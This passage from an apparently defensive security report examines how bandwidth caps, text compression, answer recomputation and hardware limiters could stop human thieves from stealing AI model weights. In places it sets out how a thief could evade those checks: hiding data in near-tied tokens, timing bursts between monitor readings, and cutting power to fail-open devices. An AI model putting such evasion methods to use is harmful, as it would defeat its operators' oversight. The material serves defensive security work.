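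They were most positive about a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a particular copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single chip, and they could still read the whole mark after some further training. They did not test whether someone could deliberately remove it. Even a perfect watermark would leave T unchanged, since it only helps the owner trace a copy after the theft. That is useful if a criminal sells the model or posts it online, but not if an intelligence service keeps its copy secret, because the owner would never be able to read the mark.

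### An attack on a public service

Brown and colleagues also modelled a complete theft from a public service. Their formula is equivalent to the one above, with c written as a fraction and f split into its parts. They assume 100 million daily users and a model of 1.8 trillion weights, which takes up 3.6 terabytes. The thief runs up to 200,000 fake accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data they receive, so the thief's share of the total output is at most 0.02%.

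What users receive greatly affects how much data may leave. The table uses the team's values that most favour the thief, with and without their assumed shrink factor of 32.

| Daily output per user | Data per user | Time for the full file | Time for the shrunken file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
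| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A service that sends out video as well as text gives a thief nearly 40,000 times as much room to smuggle out weights as one that sends only text. Brown and colleagues suggest putting the machines that produce pictures and sound outside the enclave that holds the language model's weights, so that the language model sends them only text. The operator would then measure B at the enclave's boundary, before the text becomes speech or video. This leaves the weights of the picture and sound models less well protected, though they may also be less worth stealing.

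The text-only case shows why the shrink factor matters. The team assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the thief on any given day. The thief then has about a 0.25% chance of escaping notice for 6,000 days, but an 83% chance of escaping notice for 188 days against the same defences.

The model behind these figures assumes, as its makers acknowledge, that the daily chance of detection is fixed, though a thief who takes more data per day is presumably easier to catch. The figures also assume a shrink factor of 32, which is slightly higher than any in their main tests, where the small model had already lost 8 points at 28. The table is therefore more useful for comparing services than for predicting how long a real theft would take.

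### What large providers already send out

The main objection to capping outgoing data is that popular AI services may already send out more data in a day than their model weights contain. A cap high enough to allow this traffic would also let a thief send out all the weights within hours.

Outsiders have only a few figures for how much text AI companies' models handle. Greenblatt cited a February 2024 statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly half a terabyte of text. For its 2025 developer conference, OpenAI (2025) reported that its API handled 6 billion tokens per minute. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), records the announcement on 6 October. It also gives Altman's figure of 200 million per minute for 2023, so traffic had grown thirtyfold in two years. According to The Decoder's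 *Google CEO says Pichai says people "love" AI Overviews* (2026), Google's models handled more than 16 billion tokens per minute by the first quarter of 2026.

Both of the later figures combine input and output tokens, and most of the tokens are probably input. The last column below uses a guess that a tenth are output.

| Date | Provider's figure | Text per day if all tokens were output | Text per day if a tenth were |
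|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI: 100 billion words generated per day | 0.5 terabytes | Not applicable, as the figure covers output only |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's API: 6 billion tokens per minute | 35 terabytes | 3.5 terabytes |
| April 2026 | Google: over 16 billion tokens per minute | 92 terabytes | 9 terabytes |

Even the lower estimates for 2025 and 2026 are larger than a 2-terabyte model. A thief who controlled all of OpenAI's API output, at 3.5 terabytes a day, could send out such a model, compressed tenfold, in about an hour and a half. The objection therefore rules out, for any large public service, the strongest version of Greenblatt's idea, in which the weights would stay safe even if nobody ever noticed the thief.

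The totals overstate the problem for any single model. They cover every model a company runs, including small, cheap ones that probably handle much of the traffic and that no state would spend $1 billion to steal. The totals may also count reasoning that the customer never sees. Only the companies know how their output is split between models, but Greenblatt assumed in 2024 that only about a tenth of OpenAI's came from GPT-4. If the most capable model accounted for a tenth of the 3.5 terabytes, it would send out 350 gigabytes a day, less than the 1 terabyte at the hypothetical facility.

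Heavy users make it harder to spot a thief by the amount of data he receives, because one very busy account is not by itself proof of theft. In June 2026, Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reported that OpenAI's heaviest internal user went through about 100 billion tokens a month, and that Altman knew of someone elsewhere who used more. If all those tokens were output, they would come to 13 gigabytes of text a day, an eighth of what one hypothetical site may send. If a more realistic tenth were output, they would come to 1.3 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief who could fill all of the account's output with stolen data would need about five months to take the model shrunk tenfold. If he could use only a tenth of the output, as Brown and colleagues assume, he would need more than four years, so he would want many accounts.

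### Setting the cap against the time to react

Since a public service cannot rely on the cap alone, someone has to detect the theft and stop it before it is complete. If this takes time D, the operator needs T to be longer than D, so B has to be smaller than S / (c × f × D).

The time to detect a theft, D, depends on how fast the thief takes data, so a single value is not enough. The table shows how long the thief needs to take the weights, compressed tenfold, from all ten hypothetical sites. The operator has to detect the theft and respond within that time.

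| Share of output the thief uses | Data taken per day | Time until the theft is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 terabyte | 4.8 hours |
| 10% | 100 gigabytes | 2 days |
| 1% | 10 gigabytes | 20 days |
| 0.1% | 1 gigabyte | 200 days |

In the top row's scenario, customers would complain almost at once, and 4.8 hours is enough for a prepared team to disconnect ten sites if somebody on duty has the authority to do it. It may not be enough if the staff first have to find an executive who is willing to shut down the company's main source of income. Some operators might prefer a switch that cuts the connection automatically, though every false alarm would then cause an outage.

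A patient thief is harder to stop. RAND found that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, which suggests that a state could be willing to wait. Over three years, a thief would need to take only about 180 megabytes a day from the whole facility, which is less than 0.02% of its output and too little for any plausible cap on a public service to prevent.

Replacing the model helps against such a thief, since half of an old model and half of a new one are of little use. If the company retires each model after six months, he has to take at least 1.1 gigabytes a day to finish in time. The protection is weaker when the new weights are similar to the old ones. Many new versions are lightly retrained copies of the previous one, and pieces of the two might still work together well enough to be useful. The stolen model may also remain valuable after its owner has stopped using it.

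Better detection helps too. If the daily chance of catching the thief in the bottom row were 0.1%, he would have an 82% chance of going uncaught for the 200 days. At 2% a day, his chance would fall below 2%. The company can therefore partly substitute better monitoring for a lower cap, or the reverse, depending on which is cheaper. However, nobody has published a measured detection rate for this kind of theft, so the daily chance of catching the thief is currently a guess.

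The SL5 Task Force's draft aims for more than this. Thiergart and colleagues want a hardware cap that prevents the theft of weights "even if attempts go undetected", which returns to the strongest version of Greenblatt's idea. This may be achievable for the kind of company they have in mind, one doing internal research. Suppose the company wants to keep a 2-terabyte model safe for two years from a thief who controls all the output and can compress the file tenfold. It can then send out at most 274 megabytes a day in total. That is about 137,000 answers of 500 tokens, or 137 a day for each of 1,000 researchers. People could work within that limit, but AI agents that write code all day would probably exceed it.

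If the shrink factor is 160 instead of ten, the same company can send out only 17 megabytes a day, and each researcher gets eight or nine answers. This may be why the draft does not give a figure for the cap. It leaves organisations to base the cap on the size of their model and the attackers they expect, and its appendix lists the thresholds as an open question. Thiergart and colleagues do not explain the omission, but any single figure would be wrong for most users, because companies keep the sizes of their models secret, researchers have not settled how far large models will shrink, and operators will react at different speeds.

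The draft suggests ways to work within a low cap. A company can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or have the best model write only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The draft requires other controls where the model is not much larger than its necessary output, as in the hypothetical facility, which sends out data equal to half the size of its model every day.

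## Serving more users without raising the limit

When a public service outgrows its cap, the operator can avoid raising it by shrinking each answer before it leaves the enclave, keeping more of the model's output inside, or spreading customers over several sites with separate caps. The operator can also recompute some of the answers on other machines, which doesn't reduce the data sent out but leaves a thief less room to hide anything in it. In the formula for the time a theft takes, recomputation lowers f, the share of the output that the thief controls, while the other methods lower B, the daily cap.

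In the same example of one hypothetical site, a thief has shrunk the 2-terabyte file to 200 gigabytes. If the site caps outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day and the thief controls all of it, he needs 2 days to get the file out.

### Compressing text with a language model

Redwood Research suggested in its 2024 post that a company could compress answers with a weak language model that it would not mind losing. One copy of the weak model sits inside the enclave and another in the gateway. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and arithmetic coding uses those probabilities to turn the answer into a short code. A token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes one bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The gateway's copy computes the same probabilities from the text decoded so far and uses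 them to recover the next token, so customers receive the original answer word for word.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how much real chatbot conversations can be compressed. Mistral-7B, a small open model, compressed them to 0.18 of their original size. The team then trained ten adapters, small add-on files that each tune the model to a topic such as business or fiction. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A working system would have to choose the adapter from the customer's prompt. The team's automatic selector chose correctly only 55% of the time, but the ratio rose only to 0.10 because an adapter for the wrong topic also improves compression.

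These ratios count each uncompressed token as about 15 bits, whereas ordinary text takes about 32 bits per token. With the automatic selector, the compressed text took 1.45 bits per token. At that rate, the 25 billion tokens that the hypothetical site sends each day would fit into about 4.5 gigabytes instead of 100. However, the paper also states that the ratio stays near 0.09 whichever baseline one uses, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. A fivefold saving is cautious either way. It lets the operator cut the site's cap from 100 to 20 gigabytes a day, so the thief then needs 10 days.

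Weights are much harder to compress without loss. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, an engineering blog post, reports a saving of 22%. Each weight in a 16-bit model has a sign, an exponent and a mantissa, and only the exponents are predictable enough to compress. The tenfold compression figure for the thief is higher because it allows some damage to the weights.

The main drawback of compressing text this way is the computing time it takes. In *Waiting to Decompress*, Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain of "painfully low inference speed" and point out that recent papers on such methods left out running time. Decompression at the gateway is harder than compression, because the gateway must decode each token before it can decode the next. The hypothetical site sends about 290,000 tokens a second around the clock, so the operator would need a second set of chips just to run the small model.

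The two copies of the small model also have to agree exactly. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change a probability, and one wrong token can ruin everything after it. According to UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025), the lab could not build an effective compressor until another group worked out how to make a model's calculations repeatable. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using identical hardware and software on both sides, or restarting the encoding at intervals so that an error spoils only one block. They still regard reliable compression between different machines as an open problem. The gateway could report a garbled answer without using any of the cap, because incoming messages do not count towards it, but resending the answer would use up part of the saving.

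The security of the weights does not depend on any of this equipment. The device that enforces the cap counts compressed bytes, so a thief who takes over the compressor can still send out at most 20 gigabytes a day. A thief who takes over the gateway finds a small model that anyone can download. He could read or alter customers' answers there, but that risk exists without compression too.

Operators can save more by changing the text. Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the result. The compression ratio was 0.039, compared with 0.073 for the full solutions. Choosing the most compressible version reduced accuracy by at most a few percentage points. They did not test whether the short versions were as clear or as useful for learning, which many customers would care about.

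Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model inside reproduces those questions by simulating the small one, then sends back only the ten answers. The team tested this on problems the small model had got wrong and a larger one had got right. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of them, depending on the benchmark.

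The results are weaker than they sound. The 72% comes from just 12 problems, and the small model solved 67% of the same 12 when it answered its own questions. On the competition mathematics benchmark, the small model did better alone than with the large model's help. The large model was also given the correct solutions before it answered, which it would not have in real use. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post accompanying the paper, estimates that a reliable version could lengthen a theft from one day to 250, but says the method is not ready for production.

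### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A thief who controls the machines that run the model can hide stolen data in ordinary-looking answers by changing some of the words. A filter that looks for gibberish will miss this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing the answers with what the model should have written. The service logs every prompt and answer, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample with a trusted copy of the model.

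The comparison is possible because a model's random choices of words can be reproduced. The software derives its random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always produce the same answer. In practice, the answers can differ because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depends partly on how many other requests the chips are handling. This rarely changes which token the model picks unless two candidates are almost tied. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, ran four open models honestly and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed on recomputation, and that between 41% and 87% of answers contained at least one such token.

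The verification server runs the prompt and the logged answer through the model in a single pass. At each position, it works out which token the seed should have selected, given the prompt and the logged tokens before that position. If the server generated its own answer instead, the first difference could change the rest of the text. The single pass also saves the operator money, because a model typically processes 3 to 10 times as many tokens per second this way as it does when generating text.

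The server then estimates the probability that rounding alone produced the token the customer received, and accepts the token if that probability is above a threshold. If k tokens are acceptable at some position, a thief can convey at most log₂ k bits there without being detected, which is zero bits for one token, one bit for two and two bits for four. Adding these amounts up over an answer gives an upper limit on how much data he can hide in the choice of tokens without being detected, whatever method he uses.

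The estimate is imperfect. For one model, about one honest token in 1,000 got the worst possible score, so Rinberg and colleagues added a second test. An unlikely token is "suspicious" if it is among the model's top candidates and "dangerous" if it is not. With a cut-off of eight candidates, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, while a dangerous one can carry about 17 bits because it could be anything in the vocabulary.

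The team tested models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, less than 0.5% of the output could have carried hidden data, which would slow a thief down more than 200-fold. But the prompts were ordinary. A thief posing as a customer could look for prompts that produce more near-ties, and it is not yet known how much he would gain.

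Checking a small sample of answers can be enough. Suppose the thief fills one answer in every hundred with stolen data. At that rate, he takes 1 gigabyte a day from the hypothetical site and needs 200 days to finish. A random check of 460 answers has a 99% chance of including at least one of his, and a check of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. Even the larger check covers only 0.025% of the 50 million answers the site sends each day.

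False alarms are a bigger problem. The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 1%, while its list of contributions gives 0.01%. If the rate is 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm, or about 600 answers a day in the larger check. If it is 1% per token, nearly every answer would contain one. Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how to combine the evidence from many tokens.

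Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the simplest rule, raising the alarm at the first dangerous token. In simulated streams of 250 answers, this rule flagged at least 98% of honest streams. It also missed every stream from a thief who did not know the seed, because he used only tokens the model ranked highly.

Their replacement keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when an answer contains mismatches that a near-tie would not explain, and falls otherwise. The alarm sounds when the combined score reaches 200. They calibrated it so that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, provided that the traffic stays like the calibration traffic. It caught the thief without the seed in all 1,000 simulated streams for each model, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

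A thief who knows the seed can tell where the near-ties are and change only those tokens. The new test caught him in every stream on Qwen3-32B when he hid 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B it never caught him within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate he would steal 95 megabytes a day from the hypothetical site, so the 200-gigabyte file would take almost six years, or seven months if he had broken into all ten sites. An operator would check far more than 250 answers in that time, but nobody has shown that a longer test would catch him.

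This is a good reason to keep the seed away from the machines that run the model. Rinberg and colleagues describe a trusted system that releases the random numbers for each token only after the model's machine has committed to the previous token. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions were real near-ties. If each of these had two acceptable tokens, the thief could hide at most about 0.02 bits per token, and probably less.

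Recomputation also requires trusting more equipment than compression does. The logs must be complete and match what customers received, and the thief must not be able to predict which answers the server will check. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it has to be in an enclave too, though its output can be little more than a verdict on each answer. The method detects only data hidden in the choice of tokens, not signals in the timing of messages.

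### From 2 days to 100

Suppose recomputation limits the thief to a tenth of the output. Under the 20-gigabyte daily cap, he gets 2 gigabytes a day, so the theft takes 100 days, or 10 days if he has broken into all ten sites.

| Factor | Illustrative value | Measured values |
|---|---|---|
| How far the thief shrinks the weights | 10 times | 1.3 times without loss (Cloudflare); about 14 times with a small loss, on a small model (Brown and colleagues) |
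| How far the operator shrinks the text | 5 times | 5.6 times with a plain small model, 10 times with adapters (Rinberg and colleagues) |
| Share of the output the thief can use | One tenth | Less than one two-hundredth, on a model with 30 billion weights (Rinberg and colleagues) |

The measured values for the operator's two factors are better than the illustrative ones, but they come from chat text and fairly small models. The two factors also protect against different behaviour. A thief needs 100 days only if he wants to stay hidden. If he doesn't mind being noticed, he can ignore the verification server and use the whole cap, which takes 10 days unless somebody stops him.

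The two gains do not multiply. Compression reduces the number of bytes that leave the site, while recomputation limits the hidden bits in each token, and compression does not change the number of tokens customers receive. At the measured limit of 0.5%, a thief using those hidden bits would get about 0.5 gigabytes a day out of the site and need 400 days, whether or not the operator compressed the text.

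If a company uses compression and leaves the cap at 100 gigabytes, the site can serve five times as many customers. A thief who fills the cap still needs 2 days, but a hidden thief has five times as many tokens to work with and finishes in a fifth of the time. The company therefore needs better checking to keep the same protection.

### Keeping bulky data inside

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer. If a model writes four tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer (an illustrative figure), deleting the reasoning cuts the output to a fifth. The provider has to delete it inside the enclave, because reasoning removed at the gateway has already crossed the boundary.

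The verification server still needs the deleted reasoning, because every token of the answer depends on it. If nobody checked the reasoning, a thief could alter it to steer the model towards a different answer, and that answer would pass verification. The operator therefore has to store the reasoning inside the data centre for as long as the server might check the answer.

Engineers' logs and performance data also count towards the cap, but much of this data can stay inside or leave as a summary. Customers' documents can enter in full because the cap applies only to outgoing data, and the model can send back a paragraph about a thousand-page file. However, moving more functions into the enclave, such as a document database or search engine, adds code that an attacker might exploit. Thiergart and colleagues want the enclave to contain only the minimum necessary software.

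### Splitting traffic among sites

A thief who takes over one of the ten hypothetical sites needs 2 days to steal the 200-gigabyte file, compared with 4.8 hours if a single building served every customer. The company can split the traffic further by giving each group of servers within a site its own cap.

The benefit disappears if one break-in gives a thief access to every site. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, so that the full set could be stolen before anyone has time to respond. A shared software update, a common administrator account or a batch of doctored equipment could make this possible. Sites that update on different days, under different administrators and with separate keys are less likely to be compromised together. They are also more expensive to run, which is why many companies standardise their sites.

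Every new site also adds another copy of the weights and more people whom a spy could recruit. If each site has an independent 1% chance of a successful break-in each year, a company with ten sites has nearly a 10% annual chance of at least one. Splitting the service across sites slows a theft from any one site but makes a break-in at some site more likely, so it is worthwhile only if the operator is likely to notice the break-in during the extra time the theft would take.

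Outages make the caps harder to set. When one of ten sites goes down, each of the others has to carry 11% more traffic. If the operator builds this into the caps in advance, they leave spare capacity that a thief could use on any normal day. The operator could instead let customers wait during an outage, or temporarily transfer the missing site's allowance to the other sites. But if software can make that transfer, a thief may be able to make it too.

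### Pictures, sound and agents

The assumption that a model's output is small does not hold for pictures, sound and video. Using the amounts that Brown and colleagues assumed for each user, a 100-gigabyte cap covers about 3.3 million people who each receive ten pages of text a day, but only about 67,000 if each also receives one image. If they also get half an hour of voice and half an hour of video, the cap covers 83 people.

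Compression helps much less with image, sound and video files, because they are normally compressed already. The recomputation tests also covered only text. An image has far more places to hide data than a paragraph, because the customer cannot see small changes in colour.

Generating pictures and speech outside the enclave, as Brown and colleagues suggested, is usually the best solution. A 500-token description of a picture is 2 kilobytes, several hundred times smaller than the picture itself. This works less well for a model that produces speech or images directly, because the tone of voice or the details of the picture are part of what the model adds. A company that wants to sell such a model has to accept a higher limit or a smaller service.

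Agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by issuing commands and reading the results, strain the cap in a different way, by producing a great deal of text. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives a rough tally for about 20 AI safety researchers, whose programs and agents received some 5 gigabytes a week from the models they used and sent them about 20 times as much. The output averaged 36 megabytes per person per day, so a hypothetical site with a daily cap of 100 gigabytes could serve about 2,800 such people.

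The isolated research company fares worse, since its limit of 274 megabytes a day allows only 274 kilobytes for each of its 1,000 researchers. The tally is 130 times that amount. Even with tenfold compression, the agents would use 13 times the limit.

Much of the traffic from agents is code, which shrank to a tenth of its size in the tests by Rinberg and colleagues once the small model had the right adapter. An agent can also send only the lines it has changed instead of a whole file. But the operator can't let a model paraphrase a command or program to save space, as it might with an explanation, because a small change could stop the command or program from working.

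Agents are also harder to check. The score designed by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues relies on prompts coming from the same mix as during calibration, and they warn that it may need recalibrating if prompts are chosen adaptively. An agent's next prompt depends on what happened after its last command, and the mix changes whenever customers find new uses for the agent. Long answers add to the difficulty because almost all of them will contain some honest mismatches. An operator would probably have to calibrate the score separately for agent traffic and raise the volume of that traffic in stages, which would also provide evidence of how well the defences work under load.

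## Enforcing the limits on what leaves and what enters

The theft times calculated so far assume that the cap keeps working after a thief has taken over the servers, and that the thief cannot bypass it. Whether both assumptions hold depends on the equipment and cabling. The operator also has to control what comes in, because an outside thief needs some kind of input to take over the servers.

### A cap that the servers cannot switch off

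The cheapest place for a cap is in software on the servers, but it is also the worst place, because whoever controls the servers controls the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a traffic monitor of this kind for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, so that outside inspectors could check that a company is not training new models. They call it "trivially spoofable" because the company under inspection runs the software on its own machines. An intruder with full control of those machines could fake the readings just as easily.

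Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware instead. The device can be simple enough for engineers to examine all of it. It sits on the only cable that leaves the enclave, counts bytes and holds back any excess. It doesn't have to read the data, so answers can pass through encrypted and the device needs no keys. The builder can leave out the remote administration port that most network equipment has, and set the rate limit with a switch inside a locked case.

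Most rate limiters work with an allowance that grows at a steady rate r, up to a maximum b. Each outgoing byte uses one byte of the allowance, and when none is left, further data has to wait. The device therefore lets out at most b + r × t bytes in any period of length t.

At one hypothetical site, r is 100 gigabytes a day, or about 1.2 megabytes a second. If b is one minute's allowance, about 70 megabytes, a thief gains almost nothing from it. If unused allowance can build up for a whole day, b is 100 gigabytes, and a thief sending 200 gigabytes can finish in one day instead of two. A daily quota that resets at midnight is worse, because he can send 100 gigabytes just before midnight and 100 just after, which takes less than three minutes in total on a 10-gigabit link.

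A slow cable could limit traffic to nearly the same rate. The site's cap works out at 9.3 megabits per second, and the original Ethernet standard ran at 10, or 108 gigabytes a day. Parts that could run only at that speed, if a builder could find them, would enforce a cap with no counter to tamper with. Changing the cap would then require changing the hardware, which would be harder for both the operator and a thief.

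The device has to fail closed, meaning that a fault or a loss of power stops all traffic. Some network products instead fail open. When they lose power, a relay connects the incoming and outgoing cables directly to keep the buyer online. In an enclave, such a relay would let a thief remove the cap by cutting power to the device.

Failing closed causes more outages. Running a second device alongside the first, the usual remedy, doubles the cap if both carry traffic at the full rate. The spare should stay unplugged until staff switch over by hand, or each device should get half the allowance. Thiergart and colleagues list a similar problem as an open question, that of how to provide spares for encryption devices that fail closed.

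Two rate limiters in series are much safer than one, because data moves at the lower of the two rates and a thief has to defeat both. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for checking how data centres use their chips, suggests this arrangement for parties who distrust each other, with each side making one of the devices. A single owner could buy them from two manufacturers. However, a fault in either device stops the service.

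### One-way links

A data diode lets traffic through in only one direction, regardless of the amount. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that can send light back, so changing the software cannot reverse the link.

Diodes are most useful for bringing in large files. On an ordinary connection, the receiver sends short replies to confirm what has arrived. If it sends one 40-byte reply for every two full-sized packets, taking in a 2-terabyte model produces about 27 gigabytes of outgoing traffic. That is more than a quarter of the site's daily cap, and a thief could hide data in the replies. A one-gigabit-per-second diode could bring in the whole model in about four and a half hours without letting any replies or other data out.

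With a data diode, however, the receiver can't ask for a missing packet, so the sender has to add spare data for repairs or send everything twice. The sender also doesn't know whether the transfer worked until someone reports back by another route. A diode pointing outwards doesn't slow a theft, so it still needs a rate limiter behind it.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an AI terminal that can only receive. Data comes in through a diode or a broadcast receiver, encryption keys arrive by a separate optical channel, and the model runs on the terminal. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design. It works for someone at the terminal, but a service for distant customers needs traffic both ways, so its builder could use one diode for prompts and another, followed by the limiter, for answers.

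### Cables that go around the cap

A limiter on the main connection can't stop weights from leaving the enclave through another cable. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that draws on 21 experts, warns that thieves could move weights out through management networks and covert channels as well as the main network.

The management network deserves the most attention because it reaches every server. A management port commonly runs at one gigabit per second, fast enough for a thief to send the 200-gigabyte file in 27 minutes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin left this network out of their prototype, which monitored only the main network card and the connections inside each machine. They acknowledge that a complete monitor would have to cover it.

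The safest arrangement is a management network that ends inside the enclave, so administrators have to enter the building to use it. With ten sites, the company then needs administrators near each one. If it lets them work from elsewhere, everything they see has to pass through the same limiter as the customers' answers. Short status messages would fit easily, but a remote desktop session at 2 megabits per second would take more than a fifth of the site's cap.

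Backups are a similar problem. Ordinary backup software copies whatever it finds, often to another company's cloud, and a backup of the weights is one more complete copy to protect. The hypothetical sites hardly need one, since a site that loses its copy can get another from the training site the same way it receives a new model. The site can remove backup software from the enclave and back up only the systems outside it.

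Equipment suppliers often want a permanent link for maintenance. The cooling and power systems can have one if they have no data connection to the machines in the enclave. Storage and AI servers can't have one, so their suppliers have to send an engineer, who works under escort. Isolating power, cooling and fire suppression systems that serve more than one secure area is difficult, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to do it.

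A network scan will miss a device that stays silent, so inspectors have to open the machines. Lucid Computing wants them to check inside the GPU servers at least once for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones.

### Limits between groups of machines

An operator can also put limiters inside the enclave, between racks of servers. A thief who has taken over one rack then has to get past that rack's limiter as well as the site's. The two MIRI and Lucid Computing projects provide some engineering evidence, although both were designed to distinguish training from inference, not to stop theft.

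Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two machines with two AI chips each. Answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second, and generating images produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes a second. Training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, at least 200,000 times the rate for text. The researchers concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte a second would not affect inference but would make training impractically slow. That limit would allow 86 gigabytes a day, close to the cap at the hypothetical site.

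Another training method, which communicates much less, cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the remaining bursts still set off the alarm. Limits on traffic between racks would also make it difficult for a thief to train a small imitation of the model across many racks. They would not stop the thief from training an imitation small enough for one rack, which would also be the easiest to get past the cap.

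The alarm would be less useful against a patient thief. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, and a thief who sent data in bursts between readings would go unnoticed until he had sent 2 gigabytes in an hour, which would set off a second alarm. By staying just below that threshold, he could take 48 gigabytes a day and finish the 200-gigabyte file in a little over four days. A hard limit doesn't have this weakness because it doesn't depend on readings.

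Lucid Computing's design caps each 72-chip rack at one gigabit per second, averaged over a minute. At that rate, a thief could copy out the full 2-terabyte model in under five hours. A cap against theft could be far lower. The brief's appendix, which comes from an AI-generated analysis, estimates that such a rack sends out 1 to 2 megabytes a second when it produces text at full load. It also estimates the rack's output at about 100,000 tokens a second, so three racks could produce everything the hypothetical site sends. If each rack were limited to a third of the site's cap, a thief who controlled one rack would need six days instead of two.

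The brief also has a router send each customer's request to a randomly chosen rack. Lucid Computing intends this to prevent racks from passing training data to one another, but it would also hinder a thief. If he has taken over one rack in a hundred and collects stolen data through fake accounts, on average 99 of every 100 requests from those accounts go to racks he does not control. The protection disappears if he has used the same flaw to take over every rack.

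These limits look cheap to install. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple software monitors would take a couple of person-weeks and no new equipment, though they tested on only four chips. Lucid Computing expects to use standard network components and says the main burden would fall on the model's developers, because each rack may only answer requests. To search the web or run a program, a model has to send a short instruction to a system outside the rack, which carries it out and returns the result as a new request. Ordinary text services would need only modest changes, but developers could no longer debug programs interactively on the racks or install software as needed.

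Nobody has yet attacked Lucid Computing's design, and the company was still working on a first version when it published the brief. Neither project priced a tamper-resistant hardware limiter, the device that matters most for preventing weight theft, so its cost is still unknown.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing bandwidth with its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Its announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls, many of them established practice, and singled out the bandwidth limits as more specific to protecting weights. Anthropic's longer report on the same protections describes the limits as "preliminary" and "experimental". Neither document gives the maximum rate.

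Anthropic says the limits are tied closely to detection, and that security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expected to lower the rates over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even if he had broken into many other systems. It saw the limits as a step towards moving the weights to air-gapped networks, which it said might eventually be necessary.

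To set the limits, Anthropic's staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems, which also improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. This side effect may be the most useful result for other builders. Any operator who adds such limits to an existing data centre will have to do the same work first, and will probably find some connections that nobody remembers approving.

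Anthropic also listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. It didn't say whether any of these applied to the bandwidth limits, which a thief could evade through a single unlimited path. Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls. The report's examples of these include access approval, audit logs and penetration testing, but not bandwidth limits. The list may be incomplete, but a thief would try the host with the weakest limits.

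The status of the limits since then is harder to establish. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and moved detailed security goals into separate roadmaps and risk reports. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) describes the changes in each version up to 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, but does not mention outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still counted the limits as an obstacle to theft, so the company had apparently not dropped them. Anthropic's experience suggests that a large commercial service can operate with some kind of limit, but it is much weaker evidence that the limits would hold against a state, because ASL-3 was not designed to stop state attackers.

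### Why small inputs are dangerous

The output cap works because model weights are large, but what a thief needs to send in can be tiny. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant's control systems were not connected to the internet, and the worm is generally thought to have crossed the gap on USB drives that people carried in. It was about half a megabyte, one four-millionth the size of the hypothetical model, so no plausible limit on the volume of incoming data would have kept it out.

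Stuxnet also did its damage without sending anything back. An output cap hinders theft of the weights, but it doesn't prevent sabotage, which can succeed with an input alone.

Limits on inputs are still worthwhile if they reduce the number of routes into the enclave and the file formats it accepts. Staff no longer have to watch routes that the builder removes, such as email, web browsing or open USB ports. Each format the enclave accepts needs a program to read it, and that program may have flaws. For example, a specially made image can exploit a flaw in the software that opens it and run the attacker's code.

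The public gateway could convert each customer's prompt into the numbers that stand for its tokens. The enclave would reject any message that was too long or contained anything except valid numbers. Images could arrive as plain grids of pixels. A thief who took over the gateway could still send any numbers he liked, but he could use them to attack very little software.

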